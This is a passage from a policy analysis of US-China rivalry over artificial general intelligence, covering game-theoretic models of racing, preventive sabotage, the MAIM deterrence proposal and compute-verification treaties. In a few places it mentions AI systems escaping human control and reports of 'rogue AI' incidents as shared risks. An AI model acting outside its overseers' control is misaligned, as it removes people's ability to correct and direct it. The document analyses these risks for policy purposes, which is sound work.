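In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less hopeful about cooperation. Root models the United States and China in a series of increasingly complicated games. In the simplest, a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

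Root then adds repeated play, the option of striking first, and powerful new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Rivals who keep dealing with each other therefore won't necessarily learn to cooperate. Repeated play can help in the model by Abraham and colleagues, where countries can punish a defector, but it makes competition worse in Root's model.

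Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others, and systems that do not do what people intend. Even then, the possible cooperation is on nonproliferation, which normally means keeping a technology out of other hands. The two countries could do that while each continued to develop it. Root's result therefore supports a deal to keep AGI from terrorists and smaller states better than it supports one in which Washington and Beijing limit themselves.

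### Which dangers the two countries share

AGI would create several problems at once, and rivals' interests overlap more on some than on others. A single figure for harm doesn't show these differences. In the Senate testimony described earlier, Mitre listed five problems. AGI might produce a decisive new weapon, shift the balance of power more gradually, help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, act outside human control, or make relations between states less stable.

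Two other RAND researchers, Michael Chase and William Marcellino, later examined what the United States and China would have reason to do about these problems. They concluded that at least some cooperation would probably leave both countries better able to avoid bad outcomes (*Reducing AI Risks*, 2025). They did not expect cooperation to happen by itself, and called for "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" to begin right away.

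The case for cooperation is weakest for decisive weapons, which are worth most to a country whose rival has none. Gradual shifts in power also encourage competition, although both countries could become richer at the same time. Instability is a mixed case because neither government wants an accidental war, but each may want the other to think it is ready to fight.

Misuse by amateurs gives the United States and China a much clearer reason to cooperate. A pathogen could spread to both countries. Each also depends on the other's safeguards, because someone refused by an American model can try a Chinese one, and vice versa. If one government lets its companies release models without good protections, the other's protections lose much of their value.

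AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* proposes that the United States compete for the lead in AI while working with China on shared dangers such as biological weapons. The article assumes that China will develop advanced AI even if it stays behind, so the United States cannot remove the danger by winning. It also suggests that President Trump's liking for deals between two leaders might create unexpected opportunities for agreement. The plan requires little of either side, since companies can add safeguards against misuse while still competing.

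Loss of control is equally a shared danger, but countries may have to give up more to address it. If researchers could not make a new generation of models safe in time, the only remedy might be to delay it, and the country that delayed would worry about falling behind. Governments can still start with a smaller step. Before the US-China talks planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two sides to share their concerns about losing control of AI. It cited faster AI development and recent incidents with rogue AI, but did not expect a treaty.

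Some Chinese experts hold similar views. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao writes that AI safety is one of the few areas where the two countries can still cooperate meaningfully. Xiao fears that both governments will miss the chance if they discuss AI only as a contest. These opinions come from people who want cooperation, so they are better evidence that the common interest exists than that either government will act on it.

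CNAS (2026) expects rivalry and the need for coordination to coexist in constant tension. It advises American policymakers to manage that tension and avoid both unmanaged competition and unrealistic hopes of cooperation. The two countries could then compete over military uses of AI while cooperating against misuse, as long as competition did not destroy the trust that cooperation requires.

### Why a government might race anyway

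All these arguments depend on what leaders believe about the danger. Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. If a government believes the harm is near zero, even a small head start outweighs it, and racing is the sensible choice. One such government is enough to prevent mutual restraint, because its rival would expect it to race.

Leaders need not believe in every danger from AI to agree on some restraints. A president who dismisses rogue AI may still worry about terrorists with pathogens, or about an AI-driven crisis between nuclear powers. Those worries might be enough for an agreement on safeguards or emergency communication, but probably not for one limiting AI development.

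Another objection is that a government may take the danger seriously but trust its own developers more than its rival's. It would then see racing as a safety measure, believing the world would be better off if the more careful country reached AGI first. Both governments can think this way, although they cannot both be right. Hurrying also makes a careful country less careful, and may push its rival to hurry too.

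Supporters of racing might answer that a leader can use its head start to slow down near the end and make its AGI safe. How much this would help depends on the size of the lead. The Asia Society estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models is two or three months, which would leave little time for research that nobody yet knows how to finish. Even if the research succeeded, the risks of people misusing an obedient AGI and of humans gradually losing control would remain.

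A different argument is that slowing down could be dangerous because it would prolong the uncertain years before AGI. Sarah Kreps worries about those years in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Whether the danger justifies hurrying depends on the kind of risk. Every year of tension adds to the chance of war through miscalculation, so a shorter wait would reduce it. But the chance that a new AGI escapes control depends more on how well its makers have prepared, and more time helps them prepare. Someone who fears war more than loss of control could reasonably prefer speed.

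Developers are most likely to object that safety research needs progress at the frontier. Researchers cannot be sure that what they learn from today's models will apply to much more capable ones. They also hope to use advanced AI as a research assistant. OpenAI once planned to build a roughly human-level automated researcher to work on alignment, and Google DeepMind expects future AI to help people supervise other AI. If progress in safety comes mainly from better models, a pause would delay that progress along with the danger.

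Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that better models may help, but their point about time still holds. An AI assistant of a given ability is as useful in a slow race as in a fast one, and a slow race gives researchers longer to use it before they have to deal with its successor. A fast race could make up for the lost time only if it brought much more money and computing power to safety research, but competition is more likely to draw both towards making AI more capable.

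The objection is stronger against an immediate halt than against restraint in general. Developers who need better models for safety research could keep building them as long as tests showed that they could control the new models. They would also need to be able to stop when tests showed that they couldn't, and few would dare to stop alone if they expected a rival to continue.

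## How fear of being overtaken encourages racing and attack

Rivals have reason to hold back because they share the dangers of AGI, but the power it might bring also leads them to distrust each other. If the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest, a government that waited might never get a chance to catch up, and it could not rely on a rival's promise to be generous after winning. How much this fear discourages cooperation depends on how much power AGI would bring and, even more, on how much leaders expect it to bring.

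### How AGI might lead to dominance

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough for "complete world domination", according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. The most obvious route to one is military, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, describes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He focuses mainly on superintelligence, which he thinks could follow quickly once AI can do AI research. Billions of automated scientists and engineers might then fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

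Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the technological lead of 20 to 30 years that an American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

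A country might also dominate by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule. If a country that produces a quarter of the world's output used AGI to grow by 30 per cent a year while the rest grew by 3 per cent, it would produce half the world's output in just under five years and nine tenths in about 14. But if the others adopted the same technology after three years and then grew as fast, its share would stop at about 40 per cent. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that keeps reinforcing itself, as opposed to a temporary head start.

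CNAS lists five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. AGI could raise economic growth, give one country more influence over the information people see around the world, and provide new military capabilities. It could also escape human control on a large scale, or have wider political effects. A loss of control or political upheaval could weaken the country that built AGI, so building it first would not always be an advantage. To gain growth, influence or military capabilities, a country would also have to put AGI to use, which CNAS warns may be hard.

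### What the winner might still be unable to do

Some scholars of war doubt that AGI would be decisive. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose to a capable enemy, because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. Germany conquered France in 1940 by misleading its enemies about where the main attack would come. If the French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have surrounded the attacking army. An AGI might have identified Germany's best gamble, but the plan could still have failed.

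The advantage of speed also has limits. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and netting, and an army that relied on AGI would need factories to keep replacing the equipment it lost. Winning battles also doesn't guarantee political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. Influence over information may be just as hard to turn into power. Weisiger expects people who suspect AGI propaganda to distrust even genuine messages, which could harden their resistance to an occupier.

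Nuclear weapons are probably the greatest obstacle to domination. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon points out that North Korea has a tiny economy and only 7 per cent of the US population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Faster growth from AGI would therefore not enable a country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. To do that, the country would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets.

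Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could let a country disable a rival's nuclear weapons before launch and shoot down any missiles that survived. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones might sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each surviving missile. Fearon replies to such claims that a surprise attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, and that nobody could test it beforehand. If such an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of all of them working would be about 37 per cent.

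The defender could respond in many ways, such as using decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or hiding nuclear weapons in the attacker's country. These measures are cheaper and simpler than what the attacker would need, so Fearon's argument seems stronger for the first years after AGI. It is less convincing if a country could secretly build robot armies for years before its rivals reacted. Fearon also accepts that AGI could weaken today's nuclear forces enough to set off a dangerous and expensive arms race.

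Nuclear weapons don't protect everything a country cares about. Fearon thinks AGI could improve targeting enough to help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A government might therefore race to AGI because it fears losing a smaller but still important conflict, even if it doesn't expect to rule the world.

### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence well ahead of China. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could use obedient robot police and near-perfect lie detection to make his rule permanent. He also thinks a close race would be the most dangerous kind, because neither side would dare to slow down for safety. A two-year lead, unlike a two-month one, would let democracies pause for six months at a critical moment or use much of their computing power for safety research.

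Aschenbrenner considers an international safety treaty fanciful because breakout, a secret or sudden advance by one of the parties, would be too easy. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If a lead of months in AI could be decisive, a single secret project might overturn a treaty. He adds that governments worried enough about AGI to negotiate would also understand how much they could lose by falling behind.

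Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a coalition of democracies with a similar aim. The coalition would develop AI quickly, restrict its adversaries' access to chips, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

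Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, quotes and attacks this plan in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He calls the contest a "suicide race" because he expects developers to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. Both countries would lose, whichever finished first. An American push would almost certainly lead to a Chinese one, and both countries would neglect safety in order to win.

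Tegmark proposes instead that each country develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, such as finding new medicines. National safety standards would keep AGI off the market until its makers showed that they could control it. He thinks Washington and Beijing would adopt such standards for their own protection, much as they already regulate drugs and aircraft, and could coordinate them later. That may be too hopeful, since a government might trust its own developers to control AGI and worry only about its rival's.

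Aschenbrenner's case has a different weakness. It requires a much longer US lead than the two or three months the Asia Society estimates. Stronger security and tighter chip controls might lengthen the lead, but if they didn't, the United States would be in the kind of race he most fears.

### Why a winner's promises are hard to believe

Aschenbrenner foresees a deal with China, but only after it is clear that the United States will win the race. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. But China would then depend on the goodwill of a United States strong enough to break its promises.

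Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because a state cannot make a binding promise not to exploit power it will hold later. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) names it as one of two main reasons rational states might fight even though war is costly for both. The other is that states hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, so each may misjudge what the other would accept.

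A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how the problem can lead to war. Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 1 point a year, and each values a point next year at 0.9 of a point now. All the years together are then worth 10 points. Country B has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, and the fighting itself would lose it 1 point. If it attacks, it can expect 5 points minus the 1 lost in fighting, or 4.

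Both countries would be better off agreeing to split everything equally for ever, since each would get 5 points without fighting. But suppose country A's chance of winning will rise to 80 per cent next year. A war would then be worth only 1 point to B, so A could demand nearly everything and B would have to give in. Even if A gave B the full point available this year, B could expect only about 1.9 points from peace. B therefore does better to attack now, unless A can guarantee the equal split.

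B would attack even if it understood A perfectly and knew that A didn't want a war because, as Fearon explains, it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger. In this example, however, B would prefer to wait if a war did it more than 4 points of harm. A real nuclear war would certainly harm B that much, but sabotaging a few data centres might not.

Fearon finds some of this logic in 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have made it keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

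*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the theory to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war shortly before one state develops it, mainly because of the commitment problem. On this view, the deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer would come too late, because China would have the most reason to resist just before an American victory became certain, while it still had the means. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" at that stage.

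### How an approaching finish weakens restraint

The threat of later punishment can sustain cooperation only if the rivals expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose the countries in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, play it every year and punish cheating by racing permanently. A country that cheats gets 4 points instead of 3 in the year it cheats, but 2 instead of 3 every year after.

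Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, *d*, which is the value today of a point received next year. The later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*) points today, which is at least as large as the 1-point gain when *d* is at least one half. A government that cares even moderately about the future would therefore not cheat.

The effective discount factor falls if AGI might end the contest, because a cheater might never bear the later losses. If *d* would otherwise be 0.95 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the effective factor is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. If the yearly chance is 50 per cent, the factor is just under one half, and cheating is the better choice.

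This calculation leaves out any prize for being ahead when AGI arrives. Suppose a country gets 10 extra points if it is racing alone when that happens. If *h* is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, the gain from cheating in the first year becomes 1 + 10*h*, and restraint requires a factor of at least (1 + 10*h*)/(2 + 10*h*).

| Yearly chance that AGI arrives | Effective discount factor | Factor needed without a prize | Factor needed with a prize of 10 |
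|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Without the prize, restraint can survive until the yearly chance of AGI arriving reaches about 47 per cent, but with it, restraint fails at just over 20 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real payoffs. A large enough shared harm from racing could reverse the effect, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues, where expecting AGI soon can also strengthen restraint.

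Repeated interaction cannot sustain cooperation if the first act of cheating destroys the victim. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, the threat of future punishment can't deter either of them, because the victim would be dead. A government that believed AGI would bring permanent domination would see itself in a similar position, but one that trusted its nuclear weapons to keep it safe would still have time to respond after being overtaken.

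### Preventive attack

A country that expects to lose the race may try to stop its rival from finishing. In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, but decided against it. AI projects offer many more targets. Karl Mueller lists data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them.

Mueller argues that the AI race will lead to war only if leaders become frightened or ambitious enough to consider using force and then decide that an attack is worth the risk. Hostile governments have always been common, but wars between them are rare because deterrence usually works. Discussions of AGI tend to focus on the first condition, leaders' motives.

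China might not want to stop American progress. If it planned to copy American advances and put them to better use, an attack would destroy what it hoped to copy. China would lose this reason not to attack if its leaders came to think that the first country to reach AGI could prevent everyone else from catching up.

Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack. A government can protect its AI projects with better defences, spare facilities and concealment, so that an attack is likely to fail. It can threaten to retaliate. It can also reassure its rival or offer rewards, so that leaving the projects alone looks better than attacking them. Most governments would combine these methods, but the methods can conflict. For example, openness about a project may calm a rival but also reveal where to strike.

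Threats of retaliation do little to deter small or secret attacks. A government may not know who sabotaged its data centre, and few would believe a threat to start a major war over the sabotage. Threatening equal damage to the attacker's AI projects may not help either, because a country losing the race might accept heavy damage to its own programme in exchange for crippling the leader's.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter enemy weapons that use AI. They call this strategy "AGI Rideout" and intend it to replace an all-out race, which they consider a serious danger to American security. A country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack to prevent it, and could start preparing without the rival's agreement.

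Mueller also warns the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it. The American government would find that advice hard to follow, because AI companies reach more people and often benefit from making large claims to investors. Weisiger likewise thinks preventive war over AGI is unlikely unless leaders believe such claims.

### Threatened sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the fear of attack to keep the peace. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power expects devastating retaliation if it strikes first. Under MAIM, a country that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. The rivals might start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, launch missile strikes.

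In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) assume that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They reason that governments would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is sensible to make the threats more predictable. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the proposal calls on governments to communicate, watch each other's projects, develop ways to sabotage them, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would not kill civilians.

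Such threats might lead to bargaining, because they make racing alone less attractive. With the payoffs used above, suppose a country that races alone gets 4 points if it succeeds but only 2 if its rival sabotages the project. Once the chance of sabotage is above one half, racing alone is worth less on average than the 3 points from mutual restraint. Both governments would then benefit from agreeing which projects were acceptable, since either could lose a data centre through a misunderstanding. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* goes further by proposing to put most of the computing power for advanced AI into a few secure facilities under an international organisation, where member states could watch the work and stop it at agreed limits.

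One problem with deterrence by sabotage is that a rival's progress is hard to detect. AI Frontiers points out that chips and data centres are easier to observe than better algorithms, but may not reveal how close a country is to superintelligence. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than comparable American ones. And a large purchase of chips might only be for an ordinary cloud computing service.

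False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival is close to superintelligence in 5 per cent of the years in which spies are watching it. The spies raise the alarm in 90 per cent of those years, but also in 10 per cent of the others. Over 1,000 years of watching, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three, but if it waited for better evidence, it might act too late.

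The two sides would also need a clear threshold for action. As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* explains, a plan to stop dangerous AI by force assumes that governments can detect some level of progress and interrupt it before it is too late. Neither government is likely to announce a very precise threshold, because a rival could then work safely just below it. But a vague threshold leaves the rival unsure what would provoke an attack.

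Finally, sabotage could escalate. Spying to monitor a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its technology, so even monitoring could cause a crisis. Each side might also attack early because it expected the other to. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford rejects the idea that such threats would bring stability. Hendrycks and his colleagues are probably right that governments would consider sabotage if they expected to be overtaken permanently. It is much less certain that the threat would keep them from racing, particularly if each thought it could hide its most important work.

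### Whether faster progress could be safer

Uncertainty about rivals is also why Sarah Kreps favours a faster and more open race to AGI. She compares the years before AGI with the period from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten the time in which governments have to guess about their rivals.

Kreps also thinks AGI could reduce misunderstandings. It might simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions, and warn leaders about consequences they had overlooked. Governments could keep their systems secret but use shared methods to test them and compare forecasts. Rivals who expected the same results from an action would be less likely to start a war by accident.

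Her argument assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests, computing power in use and other signs. She admits that a country that is open about its work could fall behind a secretive one. Miles Brundage's chapter gives another reason for doubt. Leading companies sometimes held back new models for many months in about 2023, but two years later they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. He attributes part of the change to tighter competition. Fearon thinks a shorter wait for AGI could be more destabilising because governments might panic.

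Kreps makes a better case for openness than for speed. A slow race in which each side could see what the other was doing would remove much of the same uncertainty and leave more time to test the models. Speed alone could make matters worse if each government learned of its rival's advances only after they had happened.

### Sharing the prize

A rising country can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make gains too, a practice called "compensation". The equivalent with AGI would be for both countries to receive it together, so that neither had to fear the other's victory.

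Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose a laboratory that both governments would support. They think countries would lose too much from AI disarmament, including new medicines and economic growth, whereas cutting nuclear arsenals frees money for housing or health care. Software, unlike a missile, can be copied at almost no cost, so the leading country could let its rival catch up immediately by sharing its best model.

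A simple promise to share would not be believable, because either country could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world. It would combine leading researchers from both countries, perhaps from OpenAI and DeepSeek, and receive both governments' AI investment. Each country would adapt the resulting model to its own politics and values. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running it about equally, since a country that could run 10,000 times as many copies as its rival would still have a huge advantage.

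The plan addresses the right fear, and it might also help with safety, because researchers would have less reason to hurry. But it reduces the commitment problem without solving it, because either government could use what its researchers learned at the laboratory in a secret project at home. The laboratory would protect both countries only as long as it stayed ahead of every such project, and they would need some way to know that it was still ahead.

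The leading country would also have to give up more. An equal division would probably require the United States to let China have far more computing power than it has now, after years of restricting its access to chips. American companies would have to lose some of their best people and their hope of winning. Washington might accept this if it feared that China was about to overtake it or attack its data centres, but a government confident of victory would see little to gain. Even with equal access, the two countries might have unequal power if one were better at using AGI in its factories and armed forces.

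Under a smaller arrangement, one country could share some of AI's benefits with another, such as new medicines or access to certain models, without the two combining their research. Mueller advises that such rewards work best if they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. The receiving country then has a reason to comply, because it would lose future benefits by breaking the agreement. It would be harder to hold the giver to its promise if AGI made that country so powerful that it no longer needed anything in return.

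## Whether a limit on AI development could be verified and kept

A joint laboratory, a pause or a cap on the size of AI models would each need fast verification. If a country could secretly gain a decisive lead within six months, its rival would need to detect the violation before then.

### Why inspectors would start with chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes monitoring computing power as one of the most promising ways to check what AI developers are doing. Software fits on a portable drive, but training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings and a great deal of electricity.

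Few companies can make those chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. China has an emerging supply chain of its own, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody could easily copy the existing one in secret.

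Chips that are already in use would be easier for inspectors to find if many were in one place. Scher and colleagues, who count in Nvidia H100 chips, think a site with 100,000 would be hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

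Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. Their draft treaty would keep the halt in place until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. It would also prevent the development of AGI that could automate AI research.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country. They would be the first members of an executive council, which could act only by consensus. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that coordinated inspections. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

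The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, three times the upper limit. People could keep using models like V3 but could not retrain them on a large scale.

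Governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size takes about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so it would be of little use for breaking the limit.

At the declared sites, inspectors would check that chips were running existing models and not training new ones. They could install cameras, measure power use, and repeat some of the declared work to check that the results matched. They could also require slower cables between the chips, because training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Chips with secure built-in monitoring would make inspections less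 intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think these are two to five years away.

The draft treaty would also ban research on more efficient general-purpose AI and on better AI chips, because such advances would undermine its limits on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, 16 chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years. Governments would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and keep track of where experts worked. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but a few of them working in secret would still be much harder to find than a data centre.

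Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips from members. Anyone caught building superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then perhaps sabotage, which would risk escalation.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. It would also mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and risking the exposure of sensitive information. They suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

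### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, uses a story to recommend a more permissive deal called Plan A. Its authors give something like Plan A only a 5–20 per cent chance of happening.

In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. The United States proposes a deal in 2029, and China accepts because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. Both countries declare their compute and stop training new models while they negotiate rules. They then move almost all AI chips to sites that the other side's auditors can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mainly because most are in very large data centres and the manufacturers' customer records would reveal many of the rest.

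Training resumes under "total research transparency". Companies publish how they train their models, but not the models themselves, which terrorists or secret projects could misuse. Each country regulates its own companies while the others watch. From the early 2030s, the United States and China gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and put huge numbers of these AIs to work on making superintelligence safe. Development restarts in 2040, or later if the problem remains unsolved.

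In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, said the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. He still put the chance of total catastrophe at 15 per cent even if governments adopted the plan.

### How long to wait, and whether to publish

MIRI's draft and Plan A both rely on declared chips and foreign inspectors, but they differ over how long governments can hold AI back. Alexander, who contributed to *AI 2040*, argues that a deal must achieve its purpose within a decade or two because treaties break down. The agreements that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. A country that had hidden 1.5 per cent of its compute might also build a dangerous AI after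 somewhat more than a decade. Meanwhile, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make cheating easier for everyone.

Scher and colleagues reply that a pause of about five years might be too short. They doubt that the first AGIs could solve the safety problem quickly, or that people could trust them to try. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project accepts that a complete halt would be better if the deal were stable and more capable AI did little to help safety research, but it considers a halt more likely to collapse into another race.

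The plans take opposite approaches to research. Publishing it would let each government see what the other's companies had discovered, but everyone else would see it too. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that open research would produce an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, making chip inspections useless. A defender answered that the plan includes measures to slow progress in algorithms, and that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

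MIRI's ban would make it less likely that anyone discovers an algorithm that makes large data centres unnecessary. But another commenter pointed out that if someone discovered one anyway, and only the US and Chinese governments knew of it, each could use it without the other noticing. Either plan would be hard to maintain after such a breakthrough.

### What would happen when the parties disagreed

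Governments may still disagree about whether to stop a worrying project after inspectors find it. In *AI 2040*, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns while it works. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that before signing, governments would want to know how disputes would be settled. The lack of a procedure for this is a serious gap in a plan that would let each country cripple the other's economy. One of the plan's authors replied that research transparency would improve on the present situation even without a formal procedure, and that the group would welcome a better one.

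Under MIRI's draft, an existing limit stays in place if the executive council cannot agree to change it. This could frustrate companies with harmless projects, but a deadlock would not automatically allow a dangerous one.

The critic also doubts that China would want Plan A, since it might expect to catch up without a deal. The plan's author pointed out that, if so, the United States might become keener on a deal. Monitoring could also threaten privacy, because equipment that can read what data centres are doing might let governments read people's conversations with AI. Plan A provides some protection for private use, but the critic sees little to stop governments from abandoning it.

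Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, questions the claim that a deal to limit AI development would work without trust, because each country would have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, and the people who decided what counted as a violation. According to the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist, and core work on them has not started or is not on track.

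### When inspections reveal too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show compliance can threaten a country's security. A government will sign only if it can see enough of its rival's activities to feel safe, and will open its own sites only if inspectors cannot learn anything too useful to that rival. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they cannot reach a deal, even if both would keep it.

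The conflict between verifying a limit and protecting military secrets is severe for AI, which is why Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that governments could verify limits on AGI. Suppose a data centre runs both a public chatbot and software for planning air strikes. An inspector who could examine everything might rule out a secret training run but would also learn about the air strikes, while one who could examine only the chatbot would not know what the other chips were doing. Even a list of sites has military value. Scher and colleagues favour concentrating chips partly because they would be easier to disable if a country broke the treaty, but this would also make them easier for a rival to disable in a surprise attack.

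Engineers hope to reduce the conflict by controlling what inspectors learn. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that would disclose only information both sides had agreed to share. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. In principle, engineers could build the system from existing parts and fit it to existing chips, but guards and inspectors would still have to make sure nobody had tampered with the wiring. MIRI's draft would forbid inspectors to take data away and rely more on automated checks at sensitive sites.

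In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects such research to reduce the cost of verification and the security concerns. But he sees severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Vaynman and Volpe's objection therefore seems strongest against rules about what armies do with AI. Checking whether a large data centre is training a new model is a narrower task and might reveal much less.

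False alarms could restart the conflict. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every technical fault as deliberate cheating. It recommends a procedure for disclosing information in stages until the two sides can tell a fault from a violation. But a country with military secrets on the suspect chips might refuse to disclose enough to clear itself.

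### How fast a rival could catch up

Even a reliable alarm would be of little use if it came too late. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between a leading country and a follower, and asks how long it could last. Both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research, and both go on acquiring chips. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, describes the progress of a follower that is still developing AI as

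d*F*ᴮ/d*t* = *a*·e^(γ*t*)·φ(*F*ᴮ)/φ(0) + δ·max(*F* − *F*ᴮ, 0)

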